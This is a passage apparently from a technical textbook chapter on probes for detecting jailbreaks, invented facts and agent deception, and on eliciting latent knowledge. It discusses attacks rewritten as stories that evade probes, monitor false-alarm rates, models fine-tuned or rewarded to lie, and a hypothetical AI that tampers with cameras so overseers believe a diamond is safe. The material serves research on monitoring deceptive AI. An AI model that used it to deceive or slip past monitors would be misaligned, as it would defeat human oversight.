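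No probe was best on every test, and the selected one still missed many attacks that unfolded over several turns or that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught more of these attacks, but running it on every prompt costs over 10,000 times as much as running a probe. The researchers therefore tried using the probe's result in clear cases and passing only the uncertain ones to Flash. One combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

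### One case in a thousand

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by giving a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because attacks are very rare. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is an attack, and that a probe detects 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests. Out of 100,000 requests, the probe catches 95 of the 100 attacks but also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

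In general, if a share *r* of requests are attacks, the detection rate is *d* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, then

share of alarms that are correct = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

Catching every attack would barely improve the result, because only 100 of 1,099 alarms, or 9%, would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095%. A developer has to measure this rate on real traffic, separately for each language and type of user, because a small increase can make false alarms far outnumber correct ones.

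Alarms that are 9% correct are too unreliable to justify closing accounts, but a company can use them to decide which requests to examine. A second check would have to process only 1,094 requests instead of 100,000. If it flagged 90% of the attacks among them and cleared 99% of the harmless requests, about 86 attacks and 10 false alarms would remain. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the second check is more likely to misclassify requests that the first one misclassified. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14.1% of harmless security questions.

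### Invented names, dates and citations

Language models sometimes make up facts, and probes can flag these while the model is still writing. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) focuses on names, dates, citations and similar details. The researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each detail in a model's answers and label it as supported or not. They then trained probes to estimate the probability that each token belongs to an invented detail.

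Labelled phrases often include correct words as well as the mistake. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be wrong. Part of the training loss uses only the highest-scoring token in each labelled phrase, so the probe doesn't have to mark "born in" as false.

On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe detected 65% of the invented details at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Adding small trainable adapters to the model's layers raised this to 72%. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, takes more compute but detected only 39%. At this false-alarm rate, an answer with 50 correct details would get about five false alarms.

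The linear probe did only slightly worse on a new topic, detecting 65% on medical questions, which were absent from the training data. Answer length mattered more. On short trivia answers, the probe detected 86%. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Training on long answers and testing on short ones lowered AUROC by less than 0.05.

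Errors in the labels limit how precisely these rates can be known. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unaltered details. The method can also miss false claims made up of real details, such as a claim that credits a real judge with someone else's ruling.

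Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model mid-answer and make it say "I don't know". On a set of short factual questions, this made the remaining answers more reliable, but meaningfully reducing invented facts also meant losing about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider the probes too unreliable for deployment.

### Deception by agents

Detecting deception is different from detecting false statements, because a false statement can be an honest mistake. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests tool-using language models under pressure to deceive, and divides deception into falsification, concealment and equivocation. The researchers fed records of Gemini agents at work into another language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied linear probes to its activations.

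The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. A combined detector for all three kinds of deception caught 35.9% at the 2% threshold. Most of the deceptive runs in this test involved falsification, so it provides little evidence about the other two kinds.

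The false-alarm rate also looks better than it is, because it is measured per turn while the detection rate is measured per run. If errors on different turns were independent, an honest agent would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm over 20 turns (1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>). Errors within a run probably cluster, which would lower this figure, but a company that monitors long runs should still measure false alarms per run.

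### Findings beside a melanoma diagnosis

In medicine, the concept output usually goes to a clinician who makes the final decision. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles. They trained it on 3,611 images in which 14 dermatologists had marked findings such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge. The system predicts which findings are present and diagnoses melanoma if at least two of them are typical of melanoma.

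In the study, clinicians diagnosed images first without help, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and the findings. Their average accuracy was 66.2%, 72.3% and 73.2%, so the diagnosis helped but the findings added no significant improvement. The findings did raise the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system's by 18%. When the system was wrong, clinicians agreed with it in 63.0% of cases without the findings and 67.9% with them. That difference could be due to chance, but it is worrying that the findings raised confidence without clearly improving accuracy.

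It is also hard to say which findings are correct, because clinicians don't agree very well with one another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the findings that two clinicians chose for the same image had an average overlap of 0.28. The overlap between a clinician and the system was about the same, at 0.27.

A later version did better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested it with 76 dermatologists. Their accuracy was 79.9% when they saw only the system's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw its findings. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The new system was more accurate and displayed only the finding it was most confident about, and either change could explain the better result. The dermatologists had also already seen the same images without the findings, so part of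 the gain may have come from looking twice. Half of the images showed melanomas, whereas most cases in a clinic are clearly benign.

Some systems also let people correct the concepts, but many people never do. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology worked with a concept bottleneck model that was right on 70% of the images. Five of them never edited a concept. Furby and colleagues conclude from this study and a larger one with a card game that concepts brought people's decisions closer to the model's without making them significantly more accurate, and that people's trust in the model was sometimes misplaced.

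Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran larger experiments with 705 non-experts. One task was to tell two species of sparrow apart, and the model was right 80% of the time. Participants were 73% accurate without help, 79% with the model's answer, 82% when they also saw concepts such as "striped chest", and 83% when they could edit the concepts. About a third of those who could edit never did. The others reached 86%, perhaps partly because they were more motivated.

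In the second task, recognising fraudulent emails, editing concepts did not improve accuracy. But when the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to identify. This may explain why the findings in the first melanoma study helped so little. Even clinicians disagree about the findings in a mole, which are harder to identify than a bird's striped chest.

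Few medical studies have tested whether explanations mislead clinicians. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies of AI explanations, six of which included concept-based ones. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six studies in the review directly tested whether explanations affect how readily clinicians accept wrong answers. Two reported a benefit, two harm, one mixed results and one no effect.

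### Detection without explanation

The first melanoma system based its diagnosis on the findings. The second has separate output heads for the diagnosis and the findings, so a displayed finding may not have contributed to the diagnosis. Yet only the second system's findings significantly improved accuracy. A finding can draw a dermatologist's attention to something important in the image even if the network didn't use that finding for its diagnosis.

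An alarm doesn't have to be faithful either, as long as its score correlates with the labelled property in the data it will be used on. The probe in *AgentDecept* can't show how Gemini arrived at a false statement, because it uses the activations of a different model. Obeso and colleagues likewise found that a probe trained on one model's activations could detect invented facts in text by other models, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's text. Such a probe may respond to signs in the text, or to information about the subject in the model that processes the text.

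Concept outputs need to be faithful when someone uses them to draw conclusions about the network itself. A developer may want to know whether a melanoma detector relies on the ink marks that surgeons draw on skin. A doctor who corrects a finding may expect the diagnosis to change accordingly. An auditor may ask whether an agent that reported a false result represented the true one internally. A probe that only detects suspicious reports can't answer that, even if it catches every false one.

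A more faithful probe might also be harder to evade. When Kramár and colleagues had attacks rewritten as stories, they kept only the prompts that drew a harmful response. The model had therefore processed these requests well enough to help with them, but the selected probe missed 42.5% of the prompts. A probe that read the internal state behind the harmful responses might have caught more, though nobody has shown that a simple probe can read such a state.

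### After the backbone changes

Companies update their models often, and a probe fitted to the old activations may not work well on the new ones. If fine-tuning changes an activation from *a* to *a* + δ, a linear probe's score, *w* · *a* + *b*, changes by *w* · δ. The score stays the same if δ is perpendicular to the concept direction *w*.

Suppose fine-tuning lowers the second number by 0.4 for every picture, and the wheel probe still uses *w* = (0, 4) and *b* = −2. The activation (1.2, 1) becomes (1.2, 0.6), and the probability of a wheel falls from 88% to 60%. For a picture whose second number was 0.8, the probability falls from 77% to 40%, so a threshold of 50% now misses it. The order of the scores hasn't changed, so AUROC stays the same, and setting *b* to −0.4 restores the original probabilities. But if fine-tuning moved the wheel information to the first number, changing *b* wouldn't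 help, and the developer would have to fit a new *w*. In both cases, the network might recognise ambulances as well as before, because its later layers can adapt.

A tool that reads a model's activations may still work after the model is lightly fine-tuned. Activation oracles trained on the original Qwen3-8B, for example, could still name the words that fine-tuned copies were hiding. But activations can change even when behaviour barely does. Obeso and colleagues trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B with a penalty for changing its predictions. The predictions stayed almost the same, but the activations changed enough to raise the probe's AUROC from about 0.85 to 0.89. Unlike an ordinary update, this training rewarded changes to what the probe reads, so the result shows only that such changes are possible.

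The labelled examples are therefore worth keeping along with the probe. After each update, the developer can run them through the new backbone, compare the detection and false-alarm rates with the old ones, and refit the probe if necessary, which takes little work once the labels exist. The developer can also keep the old backbone and its probe as a separate detector and run it on the new model's text. This requires running a second model, and the old backbone may not encode the knowledge needed to detect some of the new model's mistakes.

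If developers train a network to lower a reader's score, the score can become unreliable, because it may fall while the behaviour it was meant to detect continues.

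## What if the network represents something the concept labels cannot express?

Refitting a probe is easy with labelled examples, but nobody can label examples of a concept that people don't have, and the labels people give to cases they can't judge are unreliable. A network that outperforms its developers at some task could raise both problems.

### Chess concepts without names

A network may use predictive features that people don't, but it is usually hard to tell whether a person could learn them. Chess makes this testable, because AlphaZero plays better than any human and can supply as many examples as a student needs. McGrath and colleagues searched AlphaZero for human concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

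For a given position, the researchers took the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred and several that it rated worse, and recorded the network's activations along each. They then looked for the vector *v* that solves

minimise Σ<sub>i</sub> |*v*<sub>i</sub>| such that *v* · *a*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *a*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for every move *t*

where *a*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> is an activation from the preferred continuation and *a*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> one from a worse continuation. (The zero vector would satisfy this trivially, so the inequality needs some margin.) The preferred plan thus scores higher along *v* at every step, and nobody has to say what *v* stands for.

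Many such vectors describe familiar ideas or fit only one position. To find advanced ones, the researchers used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They also kept only concepts that they could teach to another network. This student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared its results with those of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The teaching requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates.

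A novelty test then removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in the activations for AlphaZero's own games, then from the main directions for human games. They kept the vector only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always reproduced it more closely.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

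| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The total rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. The journal gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits a score of 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15. The preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, gives the score as 44%, which also fits 7 of 16. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses adding up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would still be more than twice the standard error.

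A bigger weakness is that the human experiment had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions. The players may therefore partly have learned to expect counterintuitive moves in general. Schut and colleagues, who call the study a proof of concept, raise this possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3 immediately. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. Without it, White would be losing. On puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster improved from none of four to two of four.

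Chess players already have words for provoking a weakness and for sacrificing a queen, but AlphaZero combined the two in an unfamiliar way. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The grandmasters may have learned to use the concept, but Freiesleben's definition of a human concept also requires that someone can communicate about it.

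So a network can help people add to the list of human concepts. The study doesn't show how often this would work. It kept only concepts that lie along a single direction and that another network could learn from examples, so it doesn't measure how many of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable. Chess is also an unusually favourable case, because the students were experts and the network teaching them could solve every puzzle it set.

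Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be read with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. They describe this as a drift towards "alien" representations. The drop shows that familiar concepts become harder to read, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar ones replace them. Shape also became harder to read in AlexNet just before the answer, and explaining that didn't require an alien concept.

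### The diamond in the vault

Labels can also fail for a concept as ordinary as "the diamond is still in the vault". *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards the diamond. One network, the predictor, receives the camera footage so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure then picks the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people.

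Some of those plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the footage would look perfect. But to predict that footage correctly after a complicated series of actions, the predictor would presumably have to encode the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting the predictor to output such facts.

The natural first attempt is to add an auxiliary head, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The developers train it on clips where they are sure of the answer and hope that it will also be right about the others. They could end up with either of two reporters:

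- A **direct translator** converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor encodes what is at each point in space, for instance, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether it is inside the vault.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the footage, and reports that.

Let *T*(*x*) and *H*(*x*) be the two reporters' answers for clip *x*, and *y*(*x*) the label a person gave it. If people labelled every training clip correctly, then *T*(*x*) = *H*(*x*) = *y*(*x*) for all of them. The training loss depends only on the answers and the labels, so it is the same for both reporters. They differ only on clips that would fool a person, and the training set contains no such clips.

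Adding clips of clumsy tampering wouldn't help, because people would notice it and both reporters would answer "no". Labelling mistakes would make training favour the wrong reporter. If 10 of 1,000 training clips fooled people, the human simulator would match all 1,000 labels and the translator only 990.

None of this shows that training *would* produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so one plausible way to fail is enough for them to reject a method. A linear probe could fail without simulating a person. It could learn to report whether a diamond is visible in the footage, which fits the labels equally well and which the predictor must encode to predict the footage.

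The vault is therefore an extreme case of two concepts that always occur together. With wheels and roads, a developer can find examples of wheels without roads. Here, the developer would need correctly labelled clips in which the diamond is gone but everyone who watches believes it is there.

### Looking for truth without labels

One response is to do without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Each yes-or-no question yields two texts, one that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". A linear probe reads the language model's activation for each text and gives the probabilities *p*<sup>+</sup> and *p*<sup>−</sup> that the text is true. Before fitting the probe, the researchers subtract the average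 "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No", so that the probe doesn't simply detect the last word. They then minimise the average over all questions of

*L* = [*p*<sup>+</sup> − (1 − *p*<sup>−</sup>)]² + min(*p*<sup>+</sup>, *p*<sup>−</sup>)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 every time, which would give a loss of 0.25 per question. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and a confident, consistent pair of 1 and 0 gives a loss of 0. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever gave the higher accuracy.

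Over ten datasets and five models, contrast-consistent search was 71.2% accurate on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on labels. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search on UnifiedQA was 82.1% without the misleading questions and 83.8% with them.

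Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property *h* of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, and let *p*<sup>+</sup> = *h* and *p*<sup>−</sup> = 1 − *h*. Then

*L* = [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0

which is the lowest possible loss. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training would find it. Which probe training finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

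Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews, which the probes were supposed to sort into positive and negative. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, for contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods. Many of the probes from contrast-consistent search instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

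Opinions are more common in real data than stray words such as "banana". When the prompt included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt only showed that Alice always answers wrongly when a text is about a company. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics. The two other methods mostly stayed accurate.

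Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes in the explicit version might only detect whether Alice's word ("positive" or "negative") matches the one that ends the prompt, so the result doesn't prove that they detect a character's belief. Still, encoding what various people believe would help a language model predict what they write. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a probe that separates falsehoods people of a past era believed from ones they did not. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to that of a truth probe. A language model may already contain much of what a human simulator needs.

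*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the method by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately, which should make a distraction such as "Banana" less prominent. This can't restore the original argument, because any consistent property still satisfies the loss.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

The truth does seem to be readable in some models whose answers are false. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 tasks, which gave 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". On the addition task, for example, a model given a "Bob" prompt learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

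The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's answer agree, and tested them on Bob's, where they can differ. They scored the probes by the share of a gap that they recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on the truth in Alice's prompts. The best method, a linear probe that read the activations for both possible answers, recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. In the hardest test, the researchers trained this probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. It recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

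Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% in the same test. It needs almost no labels, so the researchers could also train it on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. The share fell to 15% when they did, even though the extra questions should have helped.

These results are encouraging for probes trained on labels, but the test is easier than the vault case. The probes had to avoid copying the model's wrong answers, whereas in the vault case they would have to avoid copying the beliefs of a person who had been fooled. The hard questions involved things like larger numbers or smaller cities, where people can still look up the answer. Probes on middle layers tended to match the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's answers instead.

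Mallen and colleagues also tried the more modest task of flagging unusual cases without saying what the truth is. A detector fitted only to probe scores on Alice's easy questions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. In the vault, such an alarm could warn that the predictor was in an unfamiliar state, but a harmless new plan might also set it off.

When two labels match throughout a probe's training data, the probe can learn the wrong one. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, rewarded a Gemma model for telling a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival, so the required answer always matched the true bit with allies and was always its opposite with rivals. A truth probe fitted on allies and tested on rivals had an AUROC of 0.006 in the last layer, meaning that it ranked almost every pair of examples with different true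 bits in the wrong order. A probe fitted on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score was not evidence that the model had stopped representing the truth.

The second probe had roughly twice as many examples. The prompt stated the secret bit, so the probe may just have read a stored copy of it. The probe also needed correct labels from the situations in which the model deceives, which for the vault would be labels for tampering that nobody can detect.

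Testing the probe more on allies wouldn't have helped. Jayabahu compared two probes in a Llama model instructed to deceive rivals. Both were 100% accurate on new ally examples, but on the same rival examples, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### From easy questions to hard ones

The hope is that training the reporter on easy questions will be enough. Some probes transfer well to new tasks. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) trained probes for Llama 3.1 70B on one judgement task at a time and tested them on five others. Unsupervised probes reached an F1 score of 0.95 or more in several cases. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), however, found that its probes generally failed on new tasks.

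The second paper links these failures to the angles between the probes' directions. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5. But angles alone are a poor guide to transfer, since the supervised probes in *Improving Preference Extraction* had similarities close to zero and still transferred fairly well.

Probes can fail to transfer to new tasks because those tasks are harder. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts worked on other simple facts but did badly on three harder kinds of factual task, whatever the wording of the prompt. A probe trained directly on one of these harder tasks had an AUROC of about 1.0, so the model's activations did contain the information, but the probes trained on simple facts used the wrong direction. On another task, which involved counting in lists of five cities, even direct training reached only about 0.8,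 and most of the drop already appeared with three cities. The model may not have encoded the answer to that task in a form that a linear probe can use.

A probe trained on one type of dishonesty can also fail on another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes transferred well among five ordinary types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, did not transfer to those five. Probes trained on another kind of lie had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the same five, well below chance. A single probe trained on all the types did well on every one, so a general direction exists, but finding it required labels from every type, just as Jayabahu's second probe required labels from the rivals.

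In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual tests are too easy because truth is often the most prominent feature in the data. One of their datasets contains political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods detected the leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy. Another dataset tests whether a method can recognise malicious computer commands after training on examples of which 99% or even 100% are safe. A third mixes mathematics with political value judgements, and a good method should report low confidence on the value judgements.

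One of the methods trained a probe on simple comparisons of numbers, then used it to judge solutions to mathematical problems. Every existing method did significantly worse on datasets with these challenges than on datasets without them, and none was reliable on any of the three. Combining several unsupervised probes, or mixing easy labelled examples with hard unlabelled ones, only partly helped.

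All of these experiments use questions with known answers so that researchers can score the probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), for instance, tests whether probes can recover what a model normally believes while it plays a character who denies the facts. It discards every question on which the model's normal answer doesn't match the answer key. That makes sense for a test of role-play, but it excludes any case where the model is right and the answer key is wrong.

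Researchers can imitate such cases by giving labellers less information than the researchers have, an approach known as sandwiching. For the vault, they could train the reporter on labels from people who see only one camera, then test it on clips where a second camera shows that the diamond is gone. A reporter that simulates the labellers would fail this test, but one that passes might be either a direct translator or a simulator of a person who watches both cameras.
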